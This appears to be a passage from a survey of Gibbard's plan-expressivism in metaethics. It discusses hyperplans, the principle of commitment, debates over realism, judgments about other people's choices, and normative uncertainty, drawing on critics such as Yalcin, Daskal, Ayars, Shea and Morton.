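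In 2022 Gibbard agrees there is a gap, and answers that the left foot was only a pick, not a choice. He now thinks the word "plan" was a mistake, and his later writings mostly avoid it because he had to keep disclaiming features that ordinary plans have and his don't. He prefers to say that believing an act permissible is permitting it to oneself, believing one must do it is requiring it of oneself, and believing one must not do it is forbidding it to oneself. Yalcin had asked whether Holmes's judgment that he ought to pack is the same state as his plan to pack. Gibbard answers that it is if planning to pack means requiring it of oneself, but not if planning includes the final pick.

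This account may seem circular. "Permitting myself to pack" sounds a lot like "thinking it permissible for me to pack", and if they mean the same thing, Gibbard has only renamed the judgment he set out to explain. He replies that Ayer faced the same complaint about approval, and could answer it by describing approval independently, as a tendency to promote the thing approved of. Gibbard can likewise describe permitting, requiring and forbidding by their role in leading to action. We could teach somebody the concept by describing this role or by relying on her existing grasp of "must", and his thesis is that she would learn the same concept either way.

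The reply breaks the circle, as long as we can describe the role without normative words. It is less clear that only normative judgments play the role. Suppose Yalcin gets tired of dithering and resolves always to start with his left foot. The resolution rules out starting with the right and leaves one option, which he then takes. He still doesn't think starting with the right would be wrong. Gibbard therefore has to say what forbidding an option involves beyond ruling it out in advance. If he appeals to preference again, he brings back the element that surprised Yalcin. None of this affects the formal model, which leaves out the pick.

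### Innocent mistakes

We often approve of someone's decision but regret the act, as when a person acts sensibly on a false belief. Gibbard thinks this mixed verdict can be right even when no one is mistaken about the facts. Daskal argues that Gibbard's account of plans rules this out.

In Gibbard's example, Socrates is in prison and must choose whether to drink the hemlock or escape. His wife, Xanthippe, considers what to do if she is Socrates. Gibbard advises planners to find people worth trusting and plan as they would. It makes sense for Socrates to trust an idealised Socrates who has thought everything through vividly and calmly. This idealised Socrates would drink, so the thing for Socrates to *plan* is to drink. But it makes sense for Xanthippe to trust an idealised Xanthippe, who would flee, so she concludes that the thing for Socrates to *do* is flee. She therefore thinks he planned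 correctly but did the wrong thing.

Daskal replies that any reason to trust the idealised Socrates about what to plan is equally a reason to trust him about what to do. Xanthippe may follow either adviser, or give some weight to both, but she should give each the same weight on both questions, so her two answers will always agree. Daskal adds that to plan an act is to identify it as the one worth choosing. If people could sensibly keep a plan while doing something else, he would no longer understand what plans were for.

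Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a possible counterexample. Someone offers you a large prize for intending to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day, and pays before the time comes to drink it. You seem to have a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Daskal points out that the puzzle depends on a reward for the intention itself, and Socrates gets no such reward. Besides, most writers on the puzzle think a rational person couldn't form the intention while knowing she would have no good reason to carry it out.

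The formal model doesn't settle this dispute. If we count planning as one of the things a person can do, a hyperplan could require Socrates to plan on drinking and later require him to flee. Daskal objects that nobody could treat such a function as a *plan*. Gibbard's later view seems to support him. If it is inconsistent to require an act of oneself and not do it, then Xanthippe, in giving both answers, recommends an inconsistent state to Socrates.

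Daskal's other case is a person whose mental constitution makes him incapable of reaching the right decision. We partly endorse and partly condemn what he does. Gibbard might have said that such a person planned well and acted wrongly, but Daskal has just argued against mixed verdicts of that kind. Daskal also argues that Gibbard's 1990 account of morality can't supply the partial endorsement, and that any expressivist who ties normative judgment as closely to action will have similar trouble. This problem is more serious than the one about Socrates, because Gibbard could drop the mixed verdict about Socrates, whereas mixed verdicts about people who couldn't have known better are part of ordinary moral thought.

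### Deciding for Mary

Ayars's main subject is judgments about other people. Suppose that I think Mary should leave her marriage. For Gibbard, this is a plan to leave if I am Mary, in exactly her situation. Ayars has three objections:

- **Disagreement.** If you think that Mary needn't leave, my plan is about what *I* am to do if I am Mary, and yours is about what *you* are to do. Ayars compares us to two people who say "I'm happy" and "I'm not", who don't contradict each other.
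- **Subject matter.** My judgment seems to be about Mary and not at all about me, just as "Zoe is nervous" is different from "if I were Zoe, I'd be nervous".
- **Conflation.** An egomaniac might think that everyone should always do what is best for *him*. He would accept that if he is Mary, he should do what is best for Mary, but deny that Mary should. Gibbard seems to have only one state for both judgments. (Ayars concedes that this case isn't decisive.)

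The objection about disagreement has more force against Gibbard's talk of planning for oneself than against the model. Whether "I'm happy" holds depends on who is at the center. "Mary should leave" doesn't depend on this, because the model always moves the center to Mary before consulting the hyperplan. No hyperplan both requires leaving in Mary's situation and permits staying, whoever is judging. But the model doesn't explain why your accepting one hyperplan should conflict with my accepting another if we each accept a hyperplan only as a guide for ourselves, so Ayars can still ask that question.

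On her own view, my judgment is a decision *for Mary* that she leave. We do something like this whenever someone delegates a choice to us. If I ask you to order for me in a restaurant and you say "you should get the burrito", you have settled what I am to do. Your decision's function is to motivate me, not you, so you needn't care whether I get the burrito. Similarly, I can think that a stranger should leave her marriage without feeling any urge to help her.

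But decisions have to fit together. If there is one burrito left, you can't decide both that I am to have it and that you are. Ayars infers that it is incoherent to think that two people should do things that can't both be done. This would make rational egoism incoherent, since egoists think that each of two rivals should take the same prize. In *An explanation of the essential publicity of practical reasons* (2024), she uses the same constraint to argue that reasons for action are essentially public. Núñez had independently reached a similar conclusion about views that give different people different aims, and traces it to the difficulty expressivists have in making sense of both disagreement and such views.

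But the constraint looks too strict. A burglar can think that the homeowner should call the police and that he himself should cut the phone line. Ayars replies that he ought to think instead that she should *try* to call and he should *try* to stop her, which they can both do.

Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can’t Pick up the Moral Slack* (2024) gives an example that is harder to treat in this way. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt, who may have only one visitor this weekend. His sister Ann knows that he has booked a luxury getaway instead. Bob should visit, but he won't, so Ann should. Ann isn't being incoherent, and her decision to go doesn't remove Bob's obligation. It doesn't help to say that Ann should visit only *if* Bob doesn't, because once she learns that he won't, she can conclude that she should visit, without any condition, and Bob still should too. Appealing to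 trying also seems out of place, because Bob promised to visit and nothing is stopping him.

Gibbard's account can handle the case of Ann and Bob because being Ann and being Bob are different occasions, and a hyperplan can require a visit on each. His account of other people's choices therefore allows for a common kind of judgment that Ayars's account rules out.

### Where the model itself is at risk

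Shea's next case involves only one agent, Claire, whose uncle is in hospital. It would be best for her to drive there and visit him, but whenever she sets out she ends up having a massage at the spa next door. She could instead stay at home and phone him, but she can't do both. She is able to visit him, though she foreseeably won't.

Philosophers disagree about whether Claire should stay at home and call. *Possibilists* say she shouldn't, because she ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her, which is visiting. *Actualists* compare what would happen if she did something with what would happen if she didn't. They conclude that she ought to visit, but also that she ought to stay at home and call, because if she didn't, her uncle would get neither a visit nor a call.

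The definition of a hyperplan rules out the actualist's pair of judgments. Let Claire's options on occasion c be to visit, go to the spa, call, or do none of these. "Claire ought to visit" requires h(c) = {visit}, and "Claire ought to stay at home and call" requires h(c) = {call}. No hyperplan satisfies both, so the model treats actualism about Claire as a contradiction. This is awkward because most expressivists want a theory of what "ought" means to be neutral between the moral views that people defend.

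Shea describes, without endorsing, a repair that makes plans relative to a set of options. A hyperplan would then specify what is permitted for each combination of occasion and option set. It could permit only visiting from the full set, and only calling from the set with visiting removed. This small change to the mathematics would make the two judgments consistent. But Shea says that anyone who makes it has let a dispute in ethics determine what planning is.

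Some judgments are about several people at once. Suppose the nursing home allows any number of visitors, but Ann and Bob's great-aunt finds more than one overwhelming. Each of them should visit, for the reasons already given, yet it isn't true that they should *both* visit. A hyperplan covers one agent's occasion at a time, so it can permit Ann's visit and permit Bob's, but it cannot forbid the combination. As Shea puts it, there is no such thing as being Ann-and-Bob, so there is no situation to plan for. One could extend the model by assigning permitted combinations to groups of occasions, but the resulting function would no longer be a plan for what to do as a particular person.

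Michael Ridge raises a related difficulty in *Expressivism and Collectives* (2018). On Gibbard's account, my judgment that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq is a plan for what to do if I am in the circumstances the United States faced. As Shea reports the argument, there is nothing it is like to be a country, so nobody can imagine being in its position and plan what to do there. Sentences about what ought to *be* the case are harder still to treat as plans. "There ought to be less pain in the world" names no agent, so there is no occasion on which a hyperplan could permit or forbid anything.

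Gibbard might reply that to think there ought to be less pain is to require oneself to want less of it, since in his special sense of "plan" people can plan what to feel as well as what to do. But this would be a plan for the person making the judgment, whereas he explained "Mary should leave" as a plan for the case of being Mary.

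## What can a fully decided agent show about ordinary agents?

Real people are undecided about most things, so Gibbard needs a way to infer what they should accept from what hyperplanners accept. He relies on the **principle of commitment**. As Morton states it, a person is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind. She may add beliefs and plans on matters she has left open, but she may not accept anything she now rejects.

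In the modus ponens example, the three fact-plan pairs that Watson leaves open correspond to the hyperstates he could reach. Packing is the thing to do in all of them, so he is committed to thinking that Holmes should pack, even if he hasn't drawn that conclusion. Morton traces the principle to an analogy with first-order logic, where a sentence follows from some premises exactly when every complete and consistent set of sentences that contains the premises also contains that sentence.

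### From planning to a factual property

Gibbard's most ambitious use of the principle is to argue that everyone who plans is committed to the claim that some factual property settles which acts are okay, meaning permitted. The argument has five steps, which Schroeter and Schroeter set out in detail.

1. A planner has to pick out situations and acts by their factual features. If two situations don't differ in any way she could notice, she can't plan to treat them differently.
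2. Take a hyperplanner, whom Gibbard calls Hera. She has decided what to permit in every possible situation, and her verdicts never differ without some factual difference. In philosophers' terms, what is okay *supervenes* on the facts.
3. In principle, we could describe every act Hera permits in factual terms and join the descriptions with "or". This gives us a factual property, perhaps an infinitely long one, that belongs to all the acts she thinks okay and to no others. So she accepts that there is such a property.
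4. Other hyperplanners permit different acts and so arrive at different properties, but each accepts that there is one.
5. Joe has made up his mind about only a few situations. However he fills in the rest, he will end up accepting that some factual property settles which acts are okay. By the principle of commitment, he is committed to this already.

In the Holmes example, a hyperplanner might require packing if there is time and staying if there isn't. For her, the okay acts are those with the property of *being either packing when there is time or staying when there isn't*. Each of the nine hyperplans yields a different property. Before Watson has any opinion, he is committed to there being such a property but not to any particular one.

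Gibbard says this property is related to being the thing to do as H2O is related to water. People understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered what water was. Similarly, someone can understand "the thing to do" without knowing which property makes acts the thing to do. It is up to people who argue about how to live to find that out.

The conclusion is less surprising than it sounds. "Property" here covers any collection of possible acts, however unrelated, and a hyperplan is by definition a function from occasions to options, so it can't assign two verdicts to the same occasion. The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is a claim about planning. Still, Gibbard derives supervenience from the nature of planning, without assuming any normative facts.

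### Hyperplanners with false beliefs about themselves

Morton thinks that the principle of commitment is either false or too weak for Gibbard's purposes. He has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he knows it. To become a hyperplanner without changing his mind, he must add an opinion while still believing that he has none. He might then believe both that the next prime minister will be a woman and that he doesn't believe this.

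No functioning agent thinks like this. But if we count only the hyperstates that a functioning agent could be in, she would know in all of them that her opinions were complete. The principle would then commit Morton to believing that his own opinions are complete, which they obviously aren't.

A more careful version would let the hyperplanner keep track of her additions, so that she can think "I used to have no view about this, but now I do". But she could still describe herself incorrectly, believing that there is some act on which she has no verdict when she has one on every act. Similarly, a consistent set of arithmetical sentences can ascribe some feature to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also include the sentence that some number lacks it. In the same way, a hyperplanner's verdicts might match a factual property exactly while she denies that there is any such property. We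 could see the match from outside, but the principle concerns only what *she* accepts, so the third step of Gibbard's argument fails.

Both difficulties come from treating fact-plan pairs as minds with opinions about themselves. They disappear on Yalcin's reading, where an occasion is just a way things might be. There is nothing peculiar about an occasion on which the next prime minister is a woman and Morton has no opinion on the subject. And whether some factual property matches what a hyperplan permits doesn't depend on anyone noticing. Being committed to a claim would then mean that it holds in every pair one leaves open, and the argument would succeed. But Gibbard would have to give up explaining commitment in terms of hyperplanners' states of mind.

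Morton's last complaint is that many of our plans are reactions to our limitations, so less limited beings would make very different plans. This is only partly right, because a hyperplanner also plans *for* limited agents, though she isn't one. Her hyperplan covers the occasion of being a forgetful person in a supermarket, and can require that person to have brought a list. But Yalcin mentions Bratman's view that we have intentions partly because we lack the mental resources to keep reweighing our options as the facts change. This gives the complaint more force, since a hyperplanner has no such shortage and therefore lacks one of the main reasons for having plans, even though her hyperplan has the structure of a plan.

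### Is the result realism?

Gibbard thinks that his argument for a factual property closes much of the gap between expressivism and realism. Schroeter and Schroeter agree that planners are committed to supervenience but deny that this amounts to realism. Realists also accept two further theses:

- **Univocity:** all competent speakers use "the right thing to do" for the same property, however much their opinions differ.
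- **Objectivity:** a speaker's own current opinions about what is right could be mistaken.

Suppose Andy's only aim in life is to clasp his hands as much as possible, and Greta's is to count blades of grass. Each uses the word "zing" to express plans. On Gibbard's account, they both mean what we mean by "the thing to do". Now suppose the right acts are in fact those that promote human flourishing. Then Andy's "zing" would have to stand for promoting human flourishing, although nothing in his use of the word is connected with that. It is more natural to say that his "zing" stands for maximising hand-clasping and hers for maximising grass-counting. In that case they are talking about different properties, and neither can be wrong about what is zing.

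Gibbard can answer from the point of view of someone who makes normative judgments. Hera always plans to maximise her own pleasure, and Zeus his own glory. She thinks Zeus is mistaken, even about what he should do himself, and will say that everyone's normative words stand for the property *she* has identified. Late in *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard adds that people who treat such a difference as a disagreement can't dismiss each other's judgments merely because they are someone else's. So Hera must explain where Zeus went wrong, perhaps by pointing to his excessive attachment to glory. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that such explanations are easy to give. Zeus can find fault with Hera's reasoning just as easily, and a neutral observer can't learn from either explanation why the two are talking about one property.

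Their criticism depends on the order of "every" and "some". Every planner is committed to there being some property that settles what is okay, but it doesn't follow that all planners are committed to the same property. The nine hyperplans in the Holmes example yield nine properties, so realists don't get the single property they wanted. Gibbard can say that asking which property is the right one is just asking how to live, and that nobody can answer this neutrally. He seems comfortable with that answer in his 2022 reply, where he says it was a mistake to call normative truths facts, because the word "fact" can come across as "rhetorical bludgeoning".

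### Other idealised agents

Decision theorists also use idealised agents. Yalcin describes a standard one, which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes and ranks those outcomes by preference. If degrees of confidence don't matter, a set of possible situations can replace the probabilities.

Even ordinary wanting depends on both beliefs and preferences. A man bitten by a dog may want to sue its owner, although he would like it best if no dog ever bit him. He prefers suing to what he thinks will happen otherwise. Yalcin concludes that explaining "ought" takes a further component, the hyperplan, because Holmes can think that he ought to pack while preferring not to. The same example counts against the suggestion, made by Rudolf Carnap and Bertrand Russell, that normative statements express wishes.

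A hyperplan sorts acts into permitted and forbidden for every agent, including agents whose aims the planner doesn't share, whereas a strategy in game theory usually covers only one player's moves. A hyperplan also allows ties, so it can permit more than one act in the same situation.

A hyperplan contains less information than a ranking in one respect, since it doesn't settle which of two forbidden options is worse. It therefore couldn't represent the actualist's advice to Claire, who won't take her best option. Shea's repair would make a hyperplan more like what economists call a choice function, which selects acceptable options from each possible menu. Under suitable consistency conditions, one can recover a ranking from such selections.

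The model also idealises ordinary thinkers. Watson's plan-laden state can have gaps, so he doesn't need a hyperplanner's foresight, but he can't make mistakes in logic or overlook a consequence of what he accepts. If he accepts two conflicting claims, he leaves no pairs open, so he trivially counts as accepting every claim. Giving a divided mind several sets of pairs would help with this problem. The model could also be read as describing what Watson is committed to, rather than what he has actually thought.

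In *Understanding What We Ought and Shall Do*, Stovall adds a component to represent intentions, including shared ones. He starts from Wilfrid Sellars's idea that "bankers ought to dress professionally" expresses a collective intention about what any banker shall do. Stovall objects that if "ought" just meant "shall", then "we ought to do it and we shall not" would be a contradiction. People do think this, though it may be irrational.

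He therefore replaces the fact-plan pair with a triple of a possible world, a *deontic* hyperplan for what people ought to do and may do, and an *intentional* hyperplan for what they shall do. A professor can then think that she ought to attend a lecture and may sit at the front or the back, while intending to sit at the front. The triple also accommodates Yalcin's decision to start with his left foot, because the judgment and the decision can now belong to separate hyperplans.

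Stovall calls a choice *single-minded* if the agent rejects every act incompatible with it, and *indifferent* if she could have picked some incompatible act without changing any of her single-minded choices. Only deontic hyperplans have to record this difference, so he suggests that merely intending to do something takes less sophistication than judging that one ought to do it. He explains shared intentions with much the same device that Gibbard uses for judgments about other people. A member of a group considers what to do from the position of each of the others.

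### Hyperplans that respond to information

Gibbard requires a hyperplan to permit the same options on occasions that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose that Holmes, like Watson, can't see the clock. No hyperplan can then treat *time* and *no time* differently, so it makes no difference which hyperplan we pair with which occasion. Yalcin infers that hyperplans might as well respond to a whole body of information, which he represents as a set of occasions. On his revised model, Holmes's state of mind has two parts. B is the set of occasions that his beliefs leave open, and H is the set of hyperplans that his normative views leave open. Holmes thinks that he ought to pack just in case

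for every h in H, h(B) contains only options in which he packs.

With two occasions there are three possible bodies of information, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hyperplans of this new kind. Here is one of them.

| What the information leaves open | What the hyperplan permits |
|---|---|
| Time or no time | Packing only |
| Time | Packing only |
| No time | Packing or staying |

If this is Holmes's hyperplan, he begins by thinking he ought to pack, since he might still catch the train. When he learns that the train has gone, he thinks he needn't pack. He has gained information, but his view about what to do in light of any given information hasn't changed. In the original model, by contrast, if he thinks he ought to pack, every pair he leaves open requires packing. Gaining information only rules out some of those pairs, and the rest still require packing, so new information alone could not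 make him give up the judgment.

In his reply, Gibbard accepts that hyperplans could be functions of bodies of information, and agrees that Holmes's purely normative views stay the same. But he asks which time the "ought" concerns, since he thinks it depends on the information Holmes will have when he acts. If Holmes expected no news, the news surprises him and he changes his mind. If he wasn't sure whether news would come, he had no definite view about what he ought to do later, only that he ought to pack if no news came and needn't if it did. Gibbard says he doesn't see why Yalcin concludes that a body of information can fix a set of options even if nobody could have exactly those beliefs, or why ruling hyperdecided states in or out shouldn't cover all thinking about what to do.

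Before any news arrives, Holmes can think "if it's too late, I needn't pack", and the question about timing, though fair, doesn't help with this thought. In the original model, all his open pairs require packing, including those in which it is too late. With a material conditional, he could accept the sentence only if he were already certain that there was time. Gibbard's own view of conditionals doesn't help either, because even given that it is too late, all of Holmes's open pairs require packing.

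On Yalcin's model, Holmes adds "it's too late" to his information as a supposition and considers what his hyperplans then permit. The resulting set contains only occasions on which it is too late and Holmes doesn't believe that it is. Anyone whose beliefs matched this set exactly would believe both that it is too late and that she doesn't believe it, the same odd combination as in Morton's example of the prime minister. No sane hyperplanner corresponds to this set, yet people reason from such suppositions all the time. Gibbard seems to have missed this, and it is a good reason to treat the elements of the model as bodies of information rather than as minds.

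Yalcin's other case concerns two poisoned pets, John's puppy and Niko's kitten. There is only enough antidote for one, and it costs too much. Jay thinks that John and Niko each ought to steal it for his own pet, though he knows they can't both do so. This seems a possible view, though Ayars would call it incoherent. To represent it, Yalcin takes Jay's information and moves the center first to John and then to Niko. This gives two bodies of information, and one hyperplan can require a theft in each.

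Gibbard's original hyperplans can also require both thefts, just as they can require a visit from both Ann and Bob. The advantage of Yalcin's version is clearer if Jay knows something that the owners don't. Suppose that Niko thinks the bottle contains tap water. An original hyperplan must depend on what Niko can recognise, so it can't require him to steal the bottle *because* it contains the antidote. In Yalcin's procedure, Jay keeps his own information and changes only whose position he is considering, so he can still think that Niko ought to steal it. We judge what other people ought to do both by their information and by our own, and a model should allow for both.

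### Being 70 percent sure

Someone might be 70 percent sure that eating meat is wrong. A set of fact-plan pairs can represent her as undecided, but not how confident she is. Mathematically, this is easy to fix by replacing the set with a probability distribution over pairs. In the Holmes example, Watson could give a total weight of 0.7 to the 6 pairs that forbid packing and 0.3 to the other 12. Negations and mixed sentences would then get probabilities in the usual way.

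It is harder to explain what the weights measure. Watson's confidence that there is time is confidence about which occasion is actual, but there is no actual hyperplan for him to be confident about.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, raise a challenge they credit to Michael Smith. Moral judgments vary independently in *certitude*, or how sure one is, and *importance*, or how much one thinks is at stake. Someone can be very sure that she has a weak reason to satisfy a whim, and doubt that she has a strong reason to let her own child die so that two children of a stranger can live. If the strength of a desire represents importance, nothing is left to represent certitude. They think Gibbard may be even worse off, because it is doubtful that plans come in degrees at all. A plan can be more or less robust, but robustness isn't certitude, since someone may hold strong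 moral opinions that change with whichever newspaper she has just read.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that an expressivism with enough structure to solve the Frege–Geach problem can also represent both how confident someone is that an act is wrong and how wrong they think it is. Using Schroeder's attitude of *being for*, he treats high confidence that an act is slightly wrong as being *strongly* for *mildly* blaming people for it.

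Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, object that a person who becomes listless may be less strongly for praising charity work but just as certain that it is right. They also doubt that we can compare the strength of such an attitude with the strength of a factual belief, although we do say that we are surer of 2 + 2 = 4 than of utilitarianism. Complete certainty would also require being for something to the maximum degree, and it is unclear what would count as that. Sepielli answers that everyone must be fully for *either blaming or not blaming*. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, because nobody can be motivated to do what she can't avoid doing.

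Beddor returns to plans in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, where he identifies one's confidence that an act is wrong with the degree to which one plans to blame people for it. If a plan is a bundle of dispositions, as Bratman thinks, its degree can be the proportion of relevant cases in which one would display them. Someone with a confidence of 0.8 that eating meat is wrong would display the dispositions involved in planning to blame people for it in 80 percent of those cases. This scale has a natural maximum, which is displaying them in every relevant case. Beddor also reports an argument by Simon Goldstein that a rational agent's degrees of planning obey the laws of probability. He considers another view, on which a plan is a belief that one will do something, and that belief itself disposes one to try. Degrees of planning would then be ordinary degrees of belief, which would make it easy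 to compare moral and factual confidence.

The listless person is still a problem for the dispositional version. She would presumably display her dispositions to blame in fewer cases, so she would count as less certain that the act is wrong.

A probability distribution over fact-plan pairs could avoid this if its weights measured certitude rather than the strength of any plan. The hyperplans could then represent importance by specifying how much resentment to feel, since Gibbard allows people to plan their feelings. Yalcin's view suits this proposal because he treats normative judgment as a state of its own, which might come in degrees that survive a loss of motivation. But an expressivist who took this route would have to explain that state without identifying it with planning, and so would give up Gibbard's most distinctive claim.
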